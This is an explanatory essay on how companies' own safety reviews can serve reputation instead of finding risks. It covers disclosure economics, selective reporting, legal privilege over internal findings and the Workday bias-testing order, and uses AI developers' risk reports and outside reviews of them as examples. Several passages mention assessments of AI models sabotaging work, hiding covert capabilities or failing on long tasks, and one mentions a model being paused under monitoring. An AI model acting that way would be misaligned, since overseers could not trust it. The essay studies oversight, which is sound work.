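# When Companies' Safety Self-Assessments Serve Reputation Rather Than Risk Discovery

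## What a company's review of its own product is meant to do

A safety self-assessment is a company's examination of the risks of its own product or conduct, done by its staff or by people it hires and directs. Carmakers crash their cars, drug companies run trials of their drugs, banks estimate how much they might lose on their loans, and developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. Regulators, courts, customers and investors rely on the results, often because no independent results exist.

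A company can put a review of its own product to two uses. *Risk discovery* means using the review to find problems and act on them. *Reputation management* means using it to influence what outsiders believe or can prove, whatever it finds. One review can serve both uses. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists checking the quality of code and training data, along with limiting risks to the company's reputation, among the ordinary purposes of an internal AI audit. The two uses are often compatible, since a company that finds and repairs a fault usually protects its reputation as well. They conflict when the review finds a serious problem and news of it would hurt the company.

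### Why insiders do the looking

Companies review their own products mostly because they can examine things that outsiders can't. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outside auditor of an AI system can typically do little more than send it questions and read the answers. The training data and earlier versions stay inside the company, often as trade secrets. Insiders can also examine the system before launch, while the company can still drop it. One outside audit the paper cites found that facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. That discovery was valuable, but such audits tend to come after a system is already in use.

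Companies are also in the best position to understand their own complex and novel systems, according to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), though they may need outside experts on effects such as those on elections or public health. The same paper describes the independence of internal auditors as "compromised". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) surveyed audits that examine how AI components fit into larger systems and found that nearly 75% took an internal approach. The researchers suspect that differences in access explain this, and they observe that auditors of medical devices and corporate IT routinely get full access. People could therefore change the arrangements that limit what outside auditors of AI can see.

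A company's review of its own product can miss problems, because users and outside researchers often see behaviour in real use that never appears in controlled tests (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026). The company's statements may also lack credibility, even when they rest on deep access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and add that outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access to judge the risk.

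### Where information gets lost

Every self-assessment involves the same decisions: whether to look, what to test, what to write down, what to conclude, what to publish, when to publish it, and who may check it. To see what can be lost at each one, suppose a company sells a small electric heater with a switch that cuts the power if the heater falls over.

Suppose three customers write in about carpets scorched by their heaters, and the complaints desk refunds them and closes the files. If nobody connects the three letters, the company makes no assessment and has nothing to hide later. Now suppose an engineer asks for tests. The laboratory uses what it has, so it knocks over 200 new heaters on a hard floor, and all 200 switch off. The customers' heaters were two years old, full of dust, and on thick carpet. Internal audits can miss the real problem in this way without anyone intending it.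 *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes how they settle on the concerns that insiders find easiest to turn into procedures, and so tend to miss what worries people outside.

The engineer persists, collects 40 used heaters and finds that four stay on. She telephones her manager, who asks her to write nothing until they understand the cause. Six months later, the file lists 200 passes and doesn't mention the four failures. If she had recorded them, someone would have had to decide whether all four counted. The company's rule requires a redesign when more than 5% of heaters fail, and four in 40 is 10%. But three of the four contained a lot of pet hair. If the company excluded those three as misuse, the failure rate would be one in 37, or 2.7%.

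The company's brochure truthfully reports 200 successes in 200 tests but omits the result for the used heaters. Or the company publishes that result in April, after the winter's stock has sold. Finally, it invites an independent laboratory to check its work, but sends only new heaters and keeps the right to approve the laboratory's report.

A careful customer now has an accurate brochure and a genuine outside certificate but still cannot learn about the four heaters, even though nobody has lied. Each step could also have an innocent explanation. The pet hair may really count as misuse, and a manager may reasonably want to know the cause before anyone writes the memo. The company's reasons are much harder to establish than its actions, which are or could be on the record.

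Outside reviews can take place on terms similar to the heater company's. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a safety report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or black out any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) also disclosed that it wrote the first draft of a summary of its tests of the model Claude Opus 5.5, that Anthropic could then edit the text, and that METR signed off on the result. Without these disclosures, readers could not have known that Anthropic had these rights or whether it used them.

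### The documents

In an *internal audit*, a company's own employees check a product or process against a stated standard. In the version that Raji and colleagues proposed for AI, a dedicated team follows the product through development, each stage produces a set of documents, and the findings can support a decision to abandon the product. They praise the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical." The audit's readers are mainly inside the company. Problems can arise when the company presents the audit to outsiders, who cannot verify it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term "audit washing" for this.

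An *incident investigation* starts with something that has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one. During limited internal use of a model for very long tasks, staff saw it fail in ways the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's work from start to finish before restoring limited access.

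The remaining three documents are specific to AI developers. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually at release. It developed from the model card, a short fact sheet that Margaret Mitchell, one of Raji's co-authors, proposed with others in 2018, and the older name is still used. Today's cards are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons, hacking, child safety and many other topics.

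A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk at which the company must act. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count another 11 companies that had followed by early 2026 (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The frameworks have similar outlines, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they differ in where they set the thresholds, how often the company must test, and how much it promises to do about a bad result.

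Publishing a framework began as a voluntary practice, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require it of the largest developers. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of compliance rules, quotes the California legislature's reason, which was that voluntary publication had become good practice but not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". The laws still leave companies a lot of room. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that developers have "significant discretion" over what to include in a report on the risks of models they use only internally.

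A *risk report* is a developer's long argument about how much danger its models pose, covering a period rather than one release. Anthropic wrote a pilot in 2025 to practise for an obligation it expected to face under its own framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose that name because they were setting out what they took the risk to be, without claiming that it met a target fixed in advance. They judged the risk of a model contributing to catastrophe through its own misbehaviour to be very low but not negligible. The exercise also served risk discovery, since they report that it made them revise their picture of the threats and supported changes in how the company trains its models.

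In February 2026 Anthropic explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one threshold, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore promised to write such reports for its strongest new models even without finding that they had crossed it. Later that month it rewrote the framework to require a risk report every three to six months. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The public version may contain redactions, and the company undertakes to disclose each one. The body of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a series of numbered claims with the evidence under each, beginning with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.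 This format helps critics challenge the claims one at a time.

### A working test

A company's motives are rarely visible, so it helps to ask about its conduct instead, specifically whether a bad finding would have changed the report or the decision.

The heater brochure is accurate, but it gives the owner of an old heater no evidence about whether old heaters fail. It would read the same whether none of the 40 used heaters had stayed on or all of them had, so someone who thought old heaters were as likely to fail as not should still think so after reading it.

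The test has two halves because a company can pass one and fail the other. It might redesign the switch and tell nobody, or publish the failures in full and go on selling the heater. OpenAI's investigation passes on the decision, because staff found something bad and the model went off limits. Anthropic's August risk report does well on disclosure. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded its February verdict. It is hard to see why a company would print that in a document meant only to reassure. Still, a company could confess one thing to gain credit for the rest, and the test cannot rule that out.

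Whether a review passes or fails also doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models might automate research, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but did not think the report had shown this. Part of the case rested on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed only because of later evidence, including its own evaluations, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. A survey that crude might have produced much the same results if the risk had been higher, so the company could be right about the risk and still lack a good way to detect a mistake.

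### What bears on motive

Internal documents come closest to showing a company's reasons. They can establish what people knew and when, and sometimes what they were trying to achieve. A note from the heater manager reading "keep this out of the file" would be stronger evidence than any brochure. But outsiders mostly get such notes through lawsuits, official investigations and leaks, so the evidence comes mainly from companies already in trouble, and somebody with a case to make has often picked the passages. One manager's note may also not reflect the company's reasons. The absence of such notes proves little, because people who expect a lawsuit tend to discuss sensitive matters by phone.

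Some reports exist in both private and public versions, which a reader with access can compare. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the 2025 pilot, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the public version of the August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but then conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The number matters because doubling the pace of progress is part of the company's own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought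 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Such a comparison shows exactly what the public did not get, but not why. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and quotes its reason, that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable for internal training measurements. It is a less natural explanation for leaving out a sentence of doubt about a company's own estimate, though a company might answer that any precise figure gives its rivals information. Comparing the two versions does not settle whether that was the real reason for the omission.

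The last kind of evidence is statistical and needs many cases. Suppose 20 heater makers each publish a failure rate, and an independent laboratory then measures all 20 products. Random errors should make some published rates too high and others too low. If 18 of the 20 companies had published a rate lower than the laboratory's, chance would be a poor explanation, because with even odds for each company, at least 18 would do so only about once in 5,000 tries. This would be strong evidence of a bias across the industry, and gathering it requires no access to company emails. It would reveal almost nothing about any one company, since two of the 20 did not publish a lower rate and several of the others may have erred honestly. It could not identify a motive either. If the industry's standard procedure calls for testing new heaters on a hard floor, all 20 companies could follow it in good faith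 and produce the same lopsided figures.

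## Why a company may prefer not to look or not to tell

The heater company left its four failures out of the brochure. Such omissions can help a company, even though, according to a well-known argument in economics, careful customers should notice the gap and assume the worst. The reasons this argument fails in practice explain much of what companies do with bad results, and help explain why some companies avoid looking for them.

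### Why silence ought to give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie, but may leave the box blank or write something vague, such as "at least three". A seller with three apples could get a better price by writing "at least three" than by leaving the box blank, so a blank box must hold fewer than three, and by the same reasoning it must hold none. Similarly, a box marked "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with the label, and the seller does best by giving the exact number. Economists call this *unravelling*.

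Grossman deliberately made the conditions unfavourable to honesty, with a single seller who will never meet these buyers again. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. Milgrom meant the model to cover firms dealing with a regulator too. If the argument held for safety results, governments would hardly need to make companies publish them, because a ban on lying would be enough.

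It rests on four assumptions:

- The seller can't lie, usually because buyers can check the statement afterwards at no cost.
- Telling costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers think carefully about why a seller has told them so little.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.

Laws against fraud help keep companies' disclosures truthful. But disclosing a detailed result can often harm an AI developer's interests, since it may help rivals or people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. A company that withholds a result may therefore have a good one.

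The third assumption fails when customers have never thought of the danger. Someone who doesn't know that dust can jam a safety switch won't wonder why the brochure doesn't mention old heaters. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) presents a model in which disclosure becomes less likely as the share of such customers grows. In the same model, a firm discloses more when it can target the information precisely enough that unaware customers stay unaware. A notice that only specialists read might be an example, because it satisfies the people who were already suspicious without alarming anyone else.

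### When nobody knows whether you looked

The failure of the fourth assumption matters most for safety testing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a manager has such information, so a manager who stays silent about bad news looks the same as one who has no news.

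In the apple example, suppose every number from zero to 100 is equally likely and only half of all sellers have counted. A blank box may now come from a seller who never counted, in which case it holds 50 apples on average, or from one who counted and is hiding a low number. Buyers can't tell which, so they pay for the average number of apples in a blank box, which works out to about 41. Sellers who counted more than 41 disclose their number and those who counted fewer keep quiet, so a seller with five apples gets the price of 41.

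As more sellers count their apples, the cutoff below which they keep quiet falls, but slowly. If buyers know that 90% of sellers have counted, those who find fewer than about 24 apples still keep quiet. At 99%, the cutoff is about nine. The full unravelling returns only when buyers are certain that everyone has counted.

In Milgrom's 1981 model, the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested a promising next step, which was to study buyers who cannot verify how many results the seller has, but did not take it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the idea to dangerous products, with firms that can pay to learn how much harm a product does. When a firm discloses nothing, consumers infer that the product may be more harmful and buy less, but the drop in sales is limited because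 the firm may not have looked. Readers of a system card with no result for some danger likewise cannot tell whether the developer tested and disliked the answer or never tested.

Companies can protect this ambiguity by contract. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, cite research on rating agencies, whose contracts guarantee secrecy for both a firm's rating and the fact that the firm bought one. They also point out that a seller's right to silence would be worthless if the law required a true answer whenever a buyer asked, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" To preserve the right, the law has to let the seller lie in reply.

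Punishing companies for withholding information may lead them to disclose less. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of being caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive. If so, the result depends on the damages going to the buyers, and a fine paid to the state wouldn't raise the price in the same way.

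### Deciding whether to look

Besides hiding a result, a company may avoid producing one, because regulators can penalize it for what it finds and discloses. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company discovered, during an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that beer spilled in manufacturing was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors' own disclosure. According to the paper, the department would never have known about the violations without the company's review.

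A small calculation shows how such an experience affects the next company's decision. Suppose a company thinks its product has a one in ten chance of having a certain defect, so p = 0.1. All amounts are in millions of dollars. If left alone, the defect would eventually cost the company H = 50 in recalls, damages and lost sales. Fixing it now would cost R = 10, and looking for it costs c = 1. Having known of the defect also adds legal exposure L, perhaps because a jury would punish a known danger more harshly, or because the test results would help people whom the product had already injured.

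A company that fixes what it finds escapes H but pays R and L, and all this happens only if the defect exists. It therefore looks only if

p(H − R − L) > c.

With L = 0, the left side is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which exceeds the cost of looking, so the company looks. With L = 45, the left side is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the company wouldn't look even if the test were free. The decision changes at L = 30, where the left side equals the cost of looking.

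Now suppose the company becomes more suspicious and puts the chance of a defect at 50%. With no penalty for knowing (L = 0), the benefit of looking rises from 4 to 20. With L = 45, it falls from −0.5 to −2.5. So when the penalty is large enough, a company has less reason to check as it becomes more suspicious.

Under the formula, a company may also have an innocent reason for not looking. If it puts the chance of a defect at 2%, the left side is only 0.8 even with no legal exposure, and the test isn't worth its cost. An outsider who knows only that the company didn't run the test can't tell whether it saw little danger or feared the answer. An internal memo expressing alarm would help distinguish the two, as would evidence that the company started testing as soon as its legal exposure was removed.

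Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, list the ways a finding can get out. A disgruntled employee may report it, a court may order loyal employees to testify, and files may turn up at the regulator in unmarked brown envelopes. Even so, companies must often look for problems in order to obey the law. At its Texas facilities, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks, which produced between four and seven million data points.

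Their model from 2000 shows why ordinary fines don't solve the problem. Suppose a leak does 50 of harm, and the regulator will find it half the time if the company has investigated but only a fifth of the time if it hasn't. With a fine of 100, the expected penalty after an investigation is 50, so a company that knows about the leak will fix it whenever fixing costs less than the harm. But a company that has never looked faces an expected penalty of only 20, which gives it too little reason to look. Looking can even leave it worse off, because if it finds a leak that costs more to fix than the harm it does, the investigation has only made a fine more likely.

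Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for companies that haven't investigated. In this example, the fine would stay at 100 for a company that had investigated and rise to 250 for one that hadn't, which makes the expected penalty 50 in both cases. A company would avoid the higher fine by investigating, whether or not it then fixed or disclosed anything. But a regulator can seldom see how hard a company looked, so they suggest basing the fine on things it can see, such as how the company detected the violation, whether it disclosed it, and what it did to correct it. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose instead to cut fines for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations, though most of the violations they report are paperwork failures.

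### Too much looking, or too little

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In that model, sellers who may keep quiet have too much incentive to investigate, and society is better off if they must disclose what they find. The results differ because the sellers lose different amounts from bad news. Shavell's seller can withhold a bad report and lose only the price of the test, while a good report raises the price of the goods, so sellers test too much. In the calculation above, L was small for Shavell's seller and large for Coors, which couldn't withhold its report.

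Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off, because a duty to disclose lets the public learn more of what companies know but also gives companies a reason to investigate less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When testing is cheap and silence is legal, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and got a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. Under a duty to disclose, buyers will believe a seller who claims not to have tested, since a seller who had tested would have had to publish the result.

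Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. If companies may keep quiet, they investigate more and reveal more good news, which helps people choose safer products. Whether this makes up for the hidden bad news depends on the size of each effect. But their basic model concerns what consumers learn before they buy and leaves out repairs, which matter at least as much for risk discovery.

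Bar-Gill and Porat do allow for repairs. In their example, a homeowner has lived in her house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. If she has to disclose any survey, she may decide not to commission one, so that buyers will assume her house is average. Shavell's result doesn't hold here, because he assumed that seller and buyer begin with the same information. If the owner may keep the survey secret, she is more likely to commission it, but buyers won't hear about the water, so any benefit depends on repairs that she makes or that buyers make as a precaution. A company can usually repair its own product. The case for letting companies keep findings confidential is therefore strongest where outsiders have some assurance that the repairs happen, and weakest where the extra tests are used mainly for marketing.

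A government could escape the trade-off by ordering the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of how narrow such orders tend to be. American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress manufacturers had to test for 30 minutes of exposure to a flame, but not for longer exposure or for poisonous smoke. Regulators know too little about products to specify every test that a careful company would run, which leaves much of the testing voluntary.

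### Running five tests and showing one

A company that looks for risks can still choose which results to show. Suppose a test passes a safe AI model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After one pass, the reader should think the probability that it is safe is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

Now suppose the company runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes a single pass if it gets one. A safe model will almost always pass at least once, but an unsafe model will too about 67% of the time, since its chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The reader's belief that the model is safe should therefore rise only to 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%. The published result is true and looks the same as if the company had run only one test, so a reader who assumes it did will be far too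 confident.

Selective reporting also leaves out information that a full report would contain. A reader who knew that all five tests had passed could be more than 99.9% sure that the model was safe. If the reader knew that only the published test had passed, the figure would be about 0.1%. The company would publish the same sentence in either case, so even a reader who knows exactly how it selects results, and correctly puts the probability of safety at 60%, can't tell the two cases apart.

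Milgrom proved a version of this for a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer avoids being fooled only if he knows how many pieces of data the salesman holds. Readers of a safety report often don't know how many tests the company ran. Drug trials had the same problem, and outside records were needed to reveal the unpublished ones.

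The 60% also depends on the tests being independent, but five slightly different versions of the same test tend to fail or succeed together. If they always did, running five would be no different from running one, and the reader could stay at 82%. Most real cases probably fall between the two figures. Running a test five times also doesn't show an intention to deceive, because engineers repeat tests to find mistakes in the tests themselves. The reader needs to know the number of runs whatever the company's reason for repeating the test.

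### Choosing the test

A company can influence what people believe without hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation but lets the prosecutor choose how to investigate.

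With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with such a result has a 30 in 60 chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge now convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and without anyone having said anything false.

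A safety test can work the same way. Suppose shops will stock a heater only if they are at least 80% sure that it's safe, and they start out 60% sure. A perfect test would get it onto the shelves 60% of the time. A test that passes every safe heater and three in eight of the dangerous ones would pass 75% of the time, and a pass would leave the shops exactly 80% sure. A company that wants only to persuade the shops therefore does best with the most lenient test that would still convince them. If the shops had started out 85% sure, the company would have done best to run no test, since the shops would stock the heater anyway and a test could only put them off.

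In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose its result. They found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Buyers who see only a pass can't tell which products barely passed. In their model, a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a certificate, which would also reduce the money wasted on testing.

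Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the audience knows how the sender designed the test and that the sender can't falsify the outcome. They think this fits registered drug trials and the outside studies that tobacco companies commissioned on the health effects of smoking, where a company could limit the study's precision but might find it hard to suppress the answer later. A company may do even better for a while if readers don't know how lenient its test is, because they will mistake a weak pass for a strong one. The model doesn't show that any particular company chose a weak test to persuade, since a laboratory may simply use whatever is available, as the heater company's did.

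### What pushes companies to look and tell

These incentives alone make it hard to explain why companies test as much as they do. One large incentive to test is that hidden defects tend to come out by themselves. In the calculation above, the company with L = 45 would look if it expected an undiscovered defect to cost it more than 65 instead of 50. A product that can burn down a house or crash a plane easily meets this condition. The incentive is weaker when the harm is slow or when nobody can trace it to the product. It was also weak for the heater company, which paid only three refunds for three scorched carpets.

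The law can also penalize a company for not looking. If a court would add 20 to what a company owes when it should have looked and didn't, the left side of the inequality becomes 0.1 × (50 + 20 − 10 − 45) = 1.5, and the company with L = 45 looks. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product does however careful it was. If it owes the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger, L is zero. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability it doesn't matter whether disclosure is compulsory, because consumers receive full compensation and the price of the product reflects its risk. In practice, though, victims often have trouble proving what injured them, and money can't fully compensate a death. L is also unlikely to disappear, because courts have a good reason to treat a company that knowingly sold a dangerous product more severely than one that honestly missed the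 danger.

Unlike Grossman's seller, most companies expect to deal with the same customers and regulators again. A seller whose boxes turn out half empty this week will get a poor price next week. A company that has published bad results before may also find that people believe its good ones. Reputation rewards honesty in this way only if customers eventually learn what they bought, which may take years when harms are rare or delayed.

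Finally, not everyone inside a company puts its finances first. Engineers often want to know whether the thing they built is dangerous, and some will test it without considering L. The heater engineer collected 40 used heaters without being told to. Such people also make a finding harder to hide, because they may take it to a regulator or a journalist. Managers can anticipate this. If they would have fixed a defect quietly, the prospect of a leak raises L and gives them a reason not to authorise the test, but if they would have left a known defect alone, it gives them a reason to fix it.

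## How legal privilege keeps internal findings secret

How much a bad safety finding hurts a company depends largely on whether people suing the company can obtain it. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called *discovery*. A company can keep some of its safety reviews out of discovery by having lawyers run them. This reduces the legal risk of looking for dangers, but also of leaving them unfixed once found.

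### What the law protects

*Attorney-client privilege* lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied an eight-part test for the privilege. In essence, someone must have sought legal advice from a lawyer acting as a lawyer, and the client must have made the communication in confidence and kept it confidential. Whoever claims the privilege must prove all of this.

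The main case on corporate legal privilege is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers for a drug company had sent its managers abroad questionnaires about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior people who would act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court extended it to lower-level employees, because they often have the information a lawyer needs.

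*Upjohn* also confirmed that the privilege covers communications but not the facts in them. If the heater engineer writes to the company's lawyer that four of 40 used heaters stayed on, the company can withhold the letter. But if an injured customer's lawyer questions her under oath about whether any used heaters stayed on, she has to answer. A laboratory notebook she kept before talking to any lawyer also doesn't become privileged when she sends the lawyer a copy. In practice, the distinction mostly helps an opponent who knows what to ask. A customer who has never heard of the 40 heaters may not think to ask about them.

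Lawyers often can't judge technical evidence alone. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an accountant who worked for a tax law firm had refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. A federal appeals court reasoned that a lawyer may need an accountant to understand a client's books, just as a lawyer may need an interpreter to understand a client who speaks a foreign language. The privilege therefore covered what the client told the accountant if the purpose was to get the lawyer's advice, but not if the client wanted the accountant's advice. Companies now rely on the same reasoning when their lawyers hire testing laboratories or data scientists.

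*Work-product protection* covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation, even if nobody sends it to a lawyer. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since an opponent can get factual material by showing that they substantially need it and have no other reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. If the heater company's laboratory had taken apart the only heater to survive a fire, the homeowner would have a good argument for seeing the results. A lawyer's own opinions and theories about the case get much stronger protection.

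Most safety reviews have both a legal and a practical purpose. The Ninth Circuit treats a review as privileged only if legal advice was its single primary purpose. In a 2014 case about the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided that legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes. The same review might therefore stay secret in one court and not in the other. Under the crime-fraud exception, at issue in litigation over Meta's research on young users, a client can also lose the privilege by using legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

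### Arranging a review to qualify

The engineer's test of the 40 heaters would probably not qualify for privilege, because she ran it out of concern about the heaters and before any lawyer was involved. A company that wants to protect its next test has to plan it differently. *Privilege Under Fire*, the law firm Baker Donelson's guide to protecting reports on data breaches, gives advice that applies just as well to heaters.

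A company has a stronger claim to privilege if its outside lawyers, rather than its engineers, hire the laboratory. It also helps if the contract states that the work is for legal advice and expected litigation, and if the legal department pays the bill, since courts look at who paid. The lawyers should also decide what to test. For heaters, this would mean choosing their age, how much dust they contain and what kind of floor they fall on. These choices can reveal what the lawyers think matters, which proved important in the Workday case.

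The company should keep work done for its lawyers apart from its ordinary quality control, if possible with a separate team or laboratory. It should avoid telling the press or a regulator that the purpose is to make heaters safer, because an opponent could quote the statement to show that the work wasn't done for a legal purpose. The report should go only to people who need it to help the lawyers.

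Those people may not include the engineers who could redesign the switch. Baker Donelson suggests a second, unprivileged report, without analysis or interpretation, for people who have to fix things. The firm also advises discussing a breach's effects and the next steps only orally until the findings are firm. A company that follows this advice may protect its findings but have trouble using them.

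### The Workday order

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform of Workday, a software company, and every application failed. He sued, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and the case has grown into a nationwide collective action. The plaintiffs wanted to see Workday's own tests for bias. In an early order in the dispute, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler recorded Workday's position that even the data underlying the tests were work product because its lawyers had to curate them, and she asked for further argument.

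She decided the question a year later, on 29 May 2026, on the basis of attorney-client privilege. Workday had submitted a detailed statement from an in-house lawyer. According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a commentary by the law firm Houston Harbaugh that quotes the order, Workday tested a tool called Candidate Skills Match under its lawyers' guidance and limited access to the data, code and results to people who needed them for legal advice. Favro, in *AI Governance*, says the order also covered tests of two other Workday tools.

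The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn*. They argued that data are facts, that code written by data scientists is engineering, and that regulations rather than lawyers had determined what to test. Workday also argued that the tests weren't relevant. Judge Beeler rejected that argument and found that they had some value as evidence, but she still let Workday withhold them. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report, she gave three reasons:

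- Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which was more than merely directing the work.
- The overall purpose was legal advice and not business.
- Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

The first reason did the most to get around *Upjohn*'s rule that facts are never privileged. Judge Beeler followed a 2004 Georgia decision, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, which treated raw data as unprivileged but protected a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to organize and analyse it. Workday claimed privilege over those choices but not over the raw applications, so the plaintiffs were in principle free to get the applications and run their own test. But the applications belonged to Workday's customers, and in the same order Judge Beeler held that Workday didn't have to produce them because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Maatman and colleagues add that some of the customers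 had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work out a solution, but until they do, the rule is of limited use to plaintiffs who can't get the applications.

If a company expects to lose legal privilege over test results by showing them to regulators, it has an incentive to withhold them, especially when the results are bad. Lawmakers can remove this incentive. Under California law, for instance, giving confidential material to the State Auditor does not waive the privilege.

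Workday still had to produce the workforce statistics it files with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and its records for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks federal contractors' compliance with employment law. Because Workday uses its own tools in hiring, these documents are relevant to whether it knew of disparities between groups.

The order is one magistrate judge's ruling on one set of facts. It doesn't decide whether Workday's tools discriminate, and other courts don't have to follow it. According to Houston Harbaugh, District Judge Rita Lin called the order "well-reasoned" and let it stand on 24 June, though the question could come up again if Workday uses its tests in its defence. The ruling depended heavily on what Workday's lawyer had sworn about how the tests worked. A company that ran the same tests as a routine compliance exercise, and brought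 in lawyers after someone complained, would have a much weaker claim.

### Advertising a test and withholding its result

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests' existence outside the lawsuit wasn't enough to waive it. The rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could hardly admit to consulting a lawyer without having to reveal the advice.

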